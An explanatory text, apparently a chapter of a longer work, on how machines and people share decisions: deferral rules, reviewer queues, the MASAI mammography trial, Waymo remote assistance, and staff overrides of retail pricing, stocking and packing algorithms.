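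Over 1,000 loaves of the first kind, the camera alone would make 200 mistakes. The inspector would make 100, and asking her would cost as much as another 50, so handing the loaves over saves the equivalent of 50 mistakes. Over 1,000 loaves of the second kind, the camera would make 120 mistakes, while handing them over would again cost the equivalent of 150. The camera should keep these loaves even though the inspector is slightly better at judging them. Where one kind of mistake is worse than another, as with mouldy bread, the same comparison works with expected costs in place of chances of error.

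The rule needs calibrated confidence because it compares the camera's estimated chance of error with a threshold. If the camera reports a 12% chance of error on loaves that it misjudges 20% of the time, it keeps them all and the bakery loses the saving. If it reports 20% when the true figure is 12%, it sends the inspector loaves that it should have judged itself. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of object and reports better results on satellite-type images of the ground.

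A camera's confidence has to be calibrated, but it also has to differ between the loaves the camera gets right and those it gets wrong. A camera that reports a 1% chance of error on every loaf, and is wrong on exactly 1% of them, is perfectly calibrated but never hands anything over. Even a camera that separates the two well can fail on a new product, because it may still give a confident score to a loaf unlike anything in its training data.

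### Training the machine around the person

The person's chance of error varies from case to case too. Suppose the camera misjudges 20% of seeded loaves and 20% of dark rye loaves. The inspector misjudges 5% of the seeded loaves but 30% of the rye, because mould is hard to see on a dark crust. The camera should hand over the seeded loaves and keep the rye. A rule based only on the camera's confidence would treat both alike.

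"Learning to defer" means training the machine on a person's past decisions as well as on the right answers, so that it learns which cases that person handles well. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues compared this method with rejection learning, which teaches a machine to abstain without regard to who takes over. At every rate of deferral, the machine and decision-maker together were more accurate when the machine had learned to defer. The best versions outperformed both the decision-maker alone and the machine alone, and gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness. Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers, so the results show that the method can exploit a known pattern of strengths, but they do not show that real staff have patterns stable enough to exploit.

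Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a single model to do both jobs. They give the model one extra possible answer, "hand over", alongside the ordinary ones. For each training case, the model assigns a share of its total score to every possible answer, and training tries to minimise

loss = −log(share for the right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share for "hand over")

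The first term is the standard penalty for giving the right answer too small a share. The second applies only to cases the person got right, and pushes the model to hand over similar cases. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

Suppose a group of loaves look the same to the camera, but 70% are sound and 30% are mouldy, and the inspector judges 90% of them correctly. The loss is lowest when the model divides its output between "sound", "mouldy" and "hand over" in the ratio 70:30:90. "Hand over" has the largest share, so the model passes these loaves to the inspector. If she were right on only 60%, the ratio would be 70:30:60 and the model would classify them as sound. This simple version leaves out any penalty for asking the inspector, which designers can add.

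Training both jobs together also helps when the model is too simple to do well on everything. The model can give up some accuracy on seeded loaves, which the inspector handles well, to do better on rye. The camera may then score worse when tested alone but be more useful to the bakery.

The method needs the inspector's judgement on many loaves whose true condition is known, and this data is expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses this cost, which grows quickly if several experts have to judge every training case. Fitting a machine closely to one person is also risky, because if the inspector retires or learns to spot mould on rye, the camera keeps sending loaves according to her old record.

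### Queues, fatigue and changing staff

So far the cost of asking has been a constant, but in practice it depends on how many other requests are waiting. Suppose one assistant answers requests from a fleet of machines and can clear 60 an hour on average. Requests arrive at random and independently, and the time each one takes varies randomly too (an exponential distribution, in the standard model with one server). The mean time from request to answer, including the minute of work, is then

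mean time = 1 / (requests cleared per hour − requests arriving per hour)

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of the assistant's time in use | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes |

When requests rise from 48 to 57 an hour, the work grows by less than a fifth, but the mean time to an answer quadruples. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing. At 48 requests an hour, the assistant is idle for a fifth of the day. That idle time keeps the mean time to an answer down to five minutes, though a manager may see it as waste.

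Which cases the machine should hand over depends on how long they wait for a person. Suppose each minute of waiting is as bad as a hundredth of a mistake, and asking has no other drawbacks. At 48 requests an hour, the wait is as bad as 0.05 of a mistake, and the case with a 0.20 chance of machine error still goes to the person. At 57 an hour, the wait is as bad as 0.20 of a mistake. The chance of machine error needed to justify a handover rises to 0.30, so the machine should keep the same case. These figures understate the harm, because every request also delays the ones behind it. One extra request adds about 25 minutes of waiting across all requests when 48 arrive an hour, and about 400 minutes when 57 do.

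Adding staff helps, particularly if they share one queue. Two assistants sharing a queue of 96 requests an hour would answer in 2.8 minutes on average instead of 5. But sharing helps only when requests arrive independently. If 300 requests reach our single assistant in one hour because of a common cause, she ends the hour with about 240 outstanding. Once arrivals return to 48 an hour, she reduces the backlog by only 12 an hour and needs 20 hours to clear it.

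Researchers have recently begun to build such limits into the deferral rule. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can answer a query or send it to human experts who have a queue. The downside of deferring therefore depends on the state of the queue, and the objective includes both the price of expert review and a penalty for keeping cases waiting. The paper compares its method with the best policy that faces the same queue. It contrasts this benchmark with an earlier one, which assumed that experts would deal immediately with every case the system admitted.

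In that setting the machine receives the right answer only for cases it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. It therefore gets no feedback on confident mistakes in the cases it keeps. The bakery could catch some of these mistakes by sending the inspector a small random sample of the loaves the camera classifies with high confidence.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) deals with several people or machines, each with a long-run limit on their workload. The system learns what each is good at as it assigns cases. Without individual limits, a single overall budget would let the system send every case to whoever was cheap and accurate, even a person with no hours left. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers the related problem of experts who change over time.

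*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how much work she has already done. Its system uses both the current case and her accumulated workload to decide whether she or the machine handles the case, so two identical scans might be assigned differently in the morning and the afternoon. Training penalises the system for deferring too much or too little, which keeps the machine's share of cases near a target such as 40%. A workplace using such a system would need to know how quickly its own staff tire, and a fatigue curve measured on other people doing other work might be a poor guide.

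### Triage of mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence from a working service comes from breast screening. In standard European practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose which mammograms needed the second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

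The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the image before switching on the marks.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
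|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled (false positives) | 772 | 765 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers per woman (95% interval 9% to 51%). The radiologists were told to recall women in about the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues say this willingness to dismiss the software's flags helped keep false positives low.

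The number of interval cancers is a better test of whether the single readers missed anything important among the low scores than the number of cancers found at screening. Interval cancers come to light between a normal screening result and the next appointment, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the AI group's rate was not more than 20% higher, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just inside that limit.

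Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, 82 against 93 in the control group. The counts are correct, but the confidence interval includes no difference, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does give good evidence that halving the reading work caused no large increase. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was also significantly higher in the AI group, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

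MASAI tested a cautious form of deferral, since a radiologist still read every mammogram and the software decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The trial gave radiologists the software's score and marks, and also changed how many of them read each mammogram. No group received only one of these changes, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the triage. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to make radiologists less inclined to recall women at low risk and more alert with women at high risk. All the mammograms came from one country's programme and one vendor's equipment, so another service would need to check how well the scores worked on its own population.

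### Price quotes at an aluminium retailer

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, studied a company that sells aluminium to other businesses and whose salespeople set a price for each quote. The researchers built a model of each salesperson from that person's past prices, so that it reproduced the person's usual policy without the day-to-day variation. In a field experiment, salespeople saw their own model's price for some quotes and could change their price in response. Profit was 11% higher on these quotes than on the control quotes.

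In this experiment, the salesperson had the final word on every quote, and the gain came from showing her a more consistent version of her own judgement. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then used the company's data to estimate whether the salesperson or the model should price each quote if only one of them did. They estimated that the model would earn more on most quotes, but that the salesperson would do better on unusual or complex ones, where she might know something about the customer that was not in the records. They proposed a further model to send each quote to whichever of the two was predicted to earn more, and estimated that this would do better than either the salespeople or the pricing models working alone.

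The estimate for routing is weaker evidence than the 11% figure because the researchers had to predict whether customers would have accepted prices that nobody had offered them. Under routing, the salesperson would also price only the awkward quotes, while her past record comes from pricing all of them.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car meets an ambiguous scene, it defers by sending a question to a pool of remote assistants. A free assistant with the right certification answers and returns to the pool. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The assistants do not steer, and the car can reject their advice.

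In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara of Waymo (2026) says that the company's cars send questions to human assistants even when they could proceed with confidence, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of these questions before anyone answers. Under the reject rule, this means Waymo had set a very low penalty for asking. That is reasonable while assistants are available, because an unnecessary question takes only seconds of a person's time.

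Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes what happened when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

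Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. It has since begun giving cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This change is consistent with the queueing formula, in which the threshold for asking should be higher when the queue is long. Its safety depends on how well the cars judge dark junctions without help, but Waymo's account does not include their error rate on this, the number of requests or the length of the delays.

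The power cut also showed the limits of treating each case separately, as most deferral rules do. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street might mean moving particular cars first. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test of the queue because it could produce many kinds of question at once.

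Other companies describe ways to protect the queue. The robotaxi company Zoox says in a letter to the senator (Christopher Nalevanko, 2026) that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will bring in more of them or offer fewer rides if necessary. Aurora says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that if nobody answers one of its driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This approach works well for one truck but less well for hundreds of taxis in narrow streets.

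Outsiders cannot check whether any of these companies has enough assistants. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven of them how often people intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Much of the report covers network delay, which for Waymo's overseas staff is about a quarter of a second each way. But the delays in San Francisco arose because requests had to wait for a person, and a faster connection would not have shortened that wait.

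A quick answer can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described a Waymo car in Austin that stopped near a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus had active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car had correctly stopped and referred the question to a person, whose mistake led it to drive on. One incident can't establish an error rate, but Markey's report fairly cites it as evidence against the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

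### Receiving only the hard cases

A person who receives only deferred cases does a different job from one who sees everything, so error rates measured on ordinary work can mislead. The inspector in the earlier example misjudges 10% of all loaves. Suppose two thirds of the loaves are easy and she misjudges 2% of them, while the rest are hard and she misjudges 26%. If the camera sends her only hard loaves, her error rate is 26%. The loaf that the camera had a 20% chance of misjudging seemed worth handing over at her average error rate of 10%, but it should then stay with the camera, even if asking her is free.

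She also slows down. If an easy case takes half a minute and a hard one two minutes, the same mixture takes a minute on average, or 60 an hour. On hard cases alone she clears 30 an hour. A manager who planned for 48 requests an hour and a five-minute wait would find the queue growing all day. The remedy is to measure both error and speed on the cases the machine will send, and to measure them again whenever the machine improves, since a better machine handles more of the easy ones itself.

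The work may also be more tiring, because people no longer get the easy cases that used to give them a pause. Waymo lets assistants log out when they feel fatigued, and the system passes their tasks to others. This is a sensible protection for the individual, but if many assistants log out during a surge, capacity falls just when requests peak. McNamara's letter says that Waymo measures its assistants' accuracy and handling time, but it publishes neither figure. MASAI provides little evidence about this fatigue, because its radiologists still read ordinary mammograms alongside the risky ones.

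Deferred cases can arrive without their context. A driver approaching a stopped school bus has watched the street for several minutes, whereas a remote assistant must understand the scene from a question and some camera images, then move on to another car. A salesperson who prices only unusual quotes may lose her sense of what ordinary customers pay, which helps her recognise an unusual quote.

An organisation could also send people a random share of easy cases. These would give staff a sense of what is normal and reveal some of the machine's confident mistakes. But they take time, and an assistant who can clear 60 requests an hour and already receives 57 has room for very few of them.

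## When staff may override prices, orders and packing plans

Under deferral, the machine chooses which cases a person sees, but in retail and logistics staff often choose for themselves. The optimiser proposes a price, an order or a packing plan for every product, and staff change the ones they disagree with. Firms permit this because a buyer may know something missing from the data, such as a local event or a supplier's plans. But she may also act on a mistaken hunch, or pursue a goal other than the one the machine optimises. A simple stock problem shows how much the reason for an override matters.

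### What an override is worth

Suppose the supermarket also sells flowers. Each bunch it sells earns £4, and each bunch left at closing time loses £1. The ordering system should keep adding bunches until the expected gain from one more equals the expected loss. If p is the profit on a sale and h is the loss on a leftover, this happens when the chance of having enough for every customer reaches

best service level = p / (p + h)

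Here that is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the shop should order enough to satisfy everyone on four days out of five. One more bunch would then have a 20% chance of earning £4 and an 80% chance of losing £1, so the expected gain and the expected loss would both be 80p.

If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 bunches and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, the 80% point is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. The system therefore orders 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 bunches.

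One buyer knows that the college next door is holding its graduation tomorrow, which raises mean demand to 130 without changing the spread. She should order 147 by the same formula. Another buyer has no such information but hates throwing flowers away, so she orders 100.

| Mean demand | Order | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117, as the system proposes | £372 |
| 100 | 100, to avoid leftovers | £360 |
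| 100 | 147, for a graduation that is not happening | £353 |
| 130 | 117, as the system proposes | £452 |
| 130 | 147, for a real graduation | £492 |

The buyer who knows about the graduation earns the shop an extra £40, while the buyer who dislikes leftovers costs it £12 a day. She may well believe she is saving money, because she can see average leftovers fall from 19 bunches to 8, but the till doesn't record the additional six or so customers a day who find the bucket empty.

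Suppose a buyer has only heard a rumour of a graduation. Ordering 147 instead of the system's 117 would lose the shop £19 if the rumour is false and gain it £40 if the rumour is true. If those are her only two choices, she should override whenever she thinks the rumour has more than about a one in three chance of being true. As with the bakery's mouldy loaves, overrides can raise profit even when most of them are wrong.

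### Car-parts buyers

Two field experiments in car-parts retailing found opposite effects of overrides on profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) found that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The retailer had a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. Its buyers overrode more than half of the tool's choices and kept the parts on the shelves.

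The company tested the buyers' overrides by following them in some stores and ignoring them in a random selection of others. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market. They reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

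New parts have little or no sales history for a tool to learn from. While cars are under warranty, dealers buy replacement parts from the original manufacturers, so the manufacturers know which parts are selling before an independent retailer does. Buyers said in interviews that they often exchange such information with suppliers. This information could plausibly explain the gain on new products, but the experiment did not test that directly because it did not vary what buyers knew.

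Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested the effect of letting buyers at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. The buyers' adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone.

The flower example suggests one reason changing the input may work better. If the buyer changes the forecast to 130, the system adds the usual allowance for uncertainty and orders 147. If she can only change the order, she may enter 130 because that is how many bunches she expects to sell. Expected profit is then £480, so the shop loses £12 of the £40 her information was worth. But the two car-parts experiments also differed in their tools and decisions, and neither compared the two kinds of override directly.

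Even a buyer with good information adds some noise. If a forecast is 10 too low and she adds 25, it ends up 15 too high. The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues separates the two effects with a standard formula:

change in error variance = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the algorithm's errors

The covariance is negative when people tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower forecasts that are too high. At this chain the change was 2,361.2 − 2 × 2,064.8, or about −1,768, so the buyers removed more error than they added. If the covariance had been half as large, their adjustments would still have tended to go in the right direction but would have made the forecasts noisier.

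Kesavan and colleagues divided 17,476 products into ten equal groups by the gross margin they had earned the year before. The top two groups accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit from buyers' adjustments to forecasts. In the third and fourth groups from the bottom, adjustments significantly reduced profit. Yet among established products, the 24 buyers had changed the forecasts for 79% of those with low margins and 82% of those with high margins. They might have done better to leave most of the low-margin products alone and spend the time on the high-margin ones. Adjustments also cut the squared forecast error on growth products by more than half but left it almost unchanged on established ones, which fits the earlier finding about new products.

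Evidence on forecast accuracy from other firms is less encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped. However, a less accurate forecast can be more profitable. In the flower shop, an upward mistake does less harm than a downward one of the same size.

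### Deciding each order or giving occasional guidance

A firm could also let a machine place the orders and occasionally ask a person for general guidance. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with leaving the final decision to the person. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed stock in a web game based on sales of three H&M products. Each participant was due to play once under each of three arrangements, which were randomly matched to the products, but some did not finish. A standard stock formula produced a suggestion in every period, and in two of the arrangements a language model could revise it and explain why.

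The score is a shop's profit as a share of what it would earn if it served every customer and had no leftovers. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula and the language model without people on the same products.

| Arrangement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula suggests, person decides | 0.466 |
| Language model decides, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model decides, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
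| Language model suggests and explains, person decides | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision scored higher than the software that advised them, both with and without the language model. People who instead guided the language model every four periods did not measurably improve on its performance alone. They had to put what they had noticed into words and wait for the next pause, and the model then had to turn their advice into quantities. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models or more frequent guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it.

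Participants' advantage came partly from noticing lost deliveries. In one version of the game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. If the target is 300 items on the shelves or in transit, and 100 of those in transit are lost, the shop will stay 100 items short until somebody writes them off. The language model sometimes failed to detect the losses and followed the formula, while participants ordered more. Participants also reacted to sudden jumps in demand, and ordered fewer blazers than the model in summer and more as autumn approached.

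The language model was useful for the same kinds of reasoning, since it too could recognise seasons and missing deliveries. Baek and colleagues think the combination worked because the person and the model made partly different mistakes. They estimated how far the average participant, with the model's help, beat the better of two benchmarks: the same person with only the formula, and the model alone. However, the gain was clear for only one product and indistinguishable from zero for the other two. Buyers who manage thousands of products also have far less time for each than students playing with one at a time.

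### Overrides that serve another goal

Managers at the fashion chain Zara often overrode a pricing tool because they were pursuing a different goal. The tool recommended clearance prices that would bring in the most revenue by the end of the sale. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) describes Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca and Felipe Caro's study of seven sales campaigns. In a pilot, managers who followed the tool increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced the tool worldwide, managers ignored its advice, sometimes more than half the time, and cut prices sooner or further than it recommended.

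Zara's managers were used to weekly reports on remaining stock and tried to clear it quickly. The more often they overrode the tool, the less revenue they tended to bring in, though this comparison was not randomised and those who overrode it more may have had stock that was harder to sell. Zara then gave managers clearer feedback on their revenue. They began to follow the tool more often, and the increase was largest among those who had overridden it most.

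Pressure from other people can have a similar effect. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers, describes a car-parts retailer whose managers used a forecasting tool to choose stock for company-owned and independent stores. They overrode the tool about equally often for both, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company stores. The managers said independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the tool as a sales ploy, and the managers tended to give way to them. The researchers judged these decisions worse because the parts would probably have sold. An owner who needs the cash for wages may reasonably disagree, because the tool's forecast doesn't account for how much cash she has.

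Overrides can also cost firms money and benefit their customers. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants play firms that competed in pairs for 60 simulated customers. Customers bought from the cheaper firm, up to a price of 4, and the firms split the sales if they charged the same. One group set prices themselves. Another could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could take the algorithm's advice and override it in any round.

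The algorithm had learned to charge 4 as long as the other firm did, and to respond to a lower price by dropping to 1 for a round. When both firms charge 4, each earns 120 a round. If one drops to 3, it takes every customer and earns 180, but the other firm's cut to 1 leaves it with 30 in the next round. Over two rounds it earns 210, compared with 240 if it had stayed at 4.

Between 45% and 86% of participants chose to use the algorithm, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could override it. But people kept undercutting its prices, and fewer used it as the games went on. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups that had access to the algorithm than in the group without it. One of those two groups could not override the algorithm once they had chosen it, so overrides were only part of the cause. Undercutting is a failure if the aim is a high joint profit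 for the firms, but customers benefit from the lower prices.

### Blocking overrides with poor predicted results

If some overrides help and others harm, a firm could try to block only the harmful ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, covering around 700,000 products, in which the online fashion retailer Zalando tested this idea. An algorithm chooses a separate discount for each product in each country to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who follow fashion closely, can replace its prices with lower ones, but they set the same discount for a product in every country.

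The researchers predicted the quality of each override by comparing the profit margin that the firm's software forecast at the manager's price with its forecast at the algorithm's price. They ran a pilot on the half of overrides with the lowest predicted quality, covering 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, they blocked the managers' prices in a random selection of product groups and let them stand in the rest. The managers did not know about the experiment. The researchers then ran a larger experiment on about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked every override in the randomly chosen groups, whatever its predicted quality. The results below are for products that managers had tried to reprice.

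| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: worse half by prediction | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −12.7% |
| Larger experiment: worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% |
| Larger experiment: better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32.1% |

In the larger experiment, blocking the better half of managers' overrides reduced profit by 32.1%, a statistically significant loss. The profit changes for all overrides and for the worse half were not significant. The better overrides were therefore valuable, and a ban on all overrides would have lost that value.

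The case for blocking the worse half is weaker. The pilot's 237% gain is so large partly because the products earned so little without blocking. One half of the pilot sample would have made a profit and the other a loss, partly cancelling each other out. The larger experiment's estimate for comparable overrides was only 10.5%, with a 95% interval from about −9% to 30%. Fashion stock that fails to sell at a higher price may also need a deeper discount later in the season, and both experiments were too short, at two weeks, to show this.

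A rough estimate from the larger experiment is that a filter blocking only the worse half of the overrides would have raised Zalando's profit on the overridden products by about 5%. These products brought in about 7% of the company's profit, so its total profit would have risen by about a third of one per cent. That would be worth having for a large retailer, but the range of uncertainty includes zero.

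A filter based on the algorithm's own forecast also can't account for anything the forecast leaves out. In the flower example, the system expects demand of 100 because it has no information about the graduation. It forecasts that ordering 147 will lose £19 and ordering 100 will lose £12. If the shop blocks every override with a forecast loss of more than £15, it will stop the order that would have gained £40 and allow the one that does lose £12.

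Zalando's filter could still separate good overrides from bad ones because many of the mistakes involved information the algorithm already had. The algorithm forecasts demand in each country separately, so it can estimate the harm from using one discount everywhere. Prices varied more between countries when the researchers blocked overrides. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the filter can also recognise some good overrides. The algorithm can move a price only so far in a week, but a manager can exceed that limit, so her price may do better in the forecast even though the algorithm was not permitted to choose it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

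A firm that wants to filter overrides should therefore be slow to block those based on new information. It could ask for a reason with each override and let through any that mention a specific event or a supplier's plans, then check whether the event took place. It could also judge overrides by how similar ones turned out, for example by treating new products differently from old ones. It should also let a random share of the overrides it would otherwise block take effect, to check the filter's predictions.

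*Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, recommends limiting adjustments to forecasts. One way to do this would be to cap the size of each adjustment, but a cap could remove the most useful ones. Baek and her co-authors cite research by Fildes and colleagues (2009) at four supply-chain companies, where small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones to improve it. A minimum size would fit that evidence better, because it would discourage minor changes but still let staff adjust for events such as a graduation.

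### Changing the plan or enforcing it

Frequent overrides can also mean that a plan is hard to carry out. At the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm designed to minimise wasted space tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures increased packing time. Some packers had information that led to a better solution than the algorithm's, while others could not follow the instructions exactly or did not want to. For example, items may fit a small box only in one awkward arrangement, so the packer tries it, gives up and fetches a bigger box.

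The researchers redesigned the algorithm to predict which packages were likely to end up in a larger box and change the instructions for those packages in advance. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, down from 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The new plan may waste a little more space on paper, but the old one wrongly assumed that packers would carry out every instruction. That fault would have remained if the researchers had treated each switch as disobedience.

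Amazon has been testing Full Facility Load Balancing, a system that rechecks staffing in a warehouse about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from quiet areas to busy ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, cites internal documents with projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called these figures inaccurate, saying that they came from hypothetical models and that managers stay in charge.

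Amazon warehouse managers have repeatedly overridden or avoided automated staffing software. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, drawing on the same outlet's reporting, describes managers who used loopholes to add staff hours and asked their superiors to turn the controls off. The managers complained that the software moved workers away from areas with urgent work and did not account for individual employees' strengths. Amazon's spokespeople replied that the complaints reflected the experience of only a few managers. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that internal plans describe "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026, with fewer manual changes to staffing.

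The managers complain about real gaps in the data, but they also have a reason to keep workers whom another area needs more. A manager who worries about her own area's productivity will want spare staff there, even if parcels are piling up elsewhere. The reports contain no figures on whether shifts with more overrides ran better or worse, so they don't show which explanation matters more. Amazon could find out by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing late parcels, injuries and labour hours with those on the other shifts.

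## Reviewing machine advice about patients, defendants and claimants

Doctors, judges and caseworkers, like shop managers, often receive a machine's advice and make the final decision themselves. But they decide about one person at a time and may never learn whether they were right. They usually also have their own evidence, such as an examination, a case file or a conversation. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, describes how they should combine this evidence with the machine's advice.

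### Combining advice with other evidence

Suppose a clinician examines a patient and puts the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at 20%. Software then analyses a scan that she has not seen, and flags a clot. It flags 60% of patients who have a clot and 10% of those who don't, so a flag is six times as likely if there is a clot. This figure of 6 is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

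new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is a 60% chance. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients like this one, 20 have a clot and 80 do not. The software flags 12 of those with a clot and 8 of those without, so 12 of the 20 patients it flags, or 60%, have a clot.

This calculation requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. A flag must be equally likely whatever the clinician's estimate was, both among patients with a clot and among patients without one. This may be nearly true if she has not seen the scan. But suppose she based her 20% on the same scan. The patients she puts at 20% tend to have a faint shadow in the lung, and that shadow also sets off the software. Among 100 such patients, it might flag 15 of the 20 with a clot and 40 of the 80 without. Only 15 of the 55 flagged patients,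 or 27%, then have a clot. If she still multiplies by 6, she counts the shadow twice and arrives at 60%. The software's published figures can be correct and still give her the wrong answer, because they describe all patients and not just those with a faint shadow.

### How reviewers misuse advice

Even when the evidence is independent, the clinician can go wrong in several ways. One is automation bias, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides into errors of commission and omission. Treating a healthy patient because of a false flag, despite evidence against it, is an error of commission, while overlooking a clot because no flag appeared is an error of omission.

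Anchoring happens earlier, while she is forming her own view. If she sees the flag before she examines the patient, the symptoms may seem more worrying, and she may put the chance at 40% instead of 20%. Multiplying the odds by 6 then takes her to 80%.

She can also give good advice too little weight, moving from 20% to 30% when she should move to 60%. Or she may ignore the flag altogether because the software missed a clot last week, which researchers call algorithm aversion. One miss is a poor reason to ignore it, because the likelihood ratio of 6 already accounts for the 40% of clots that the software misses.

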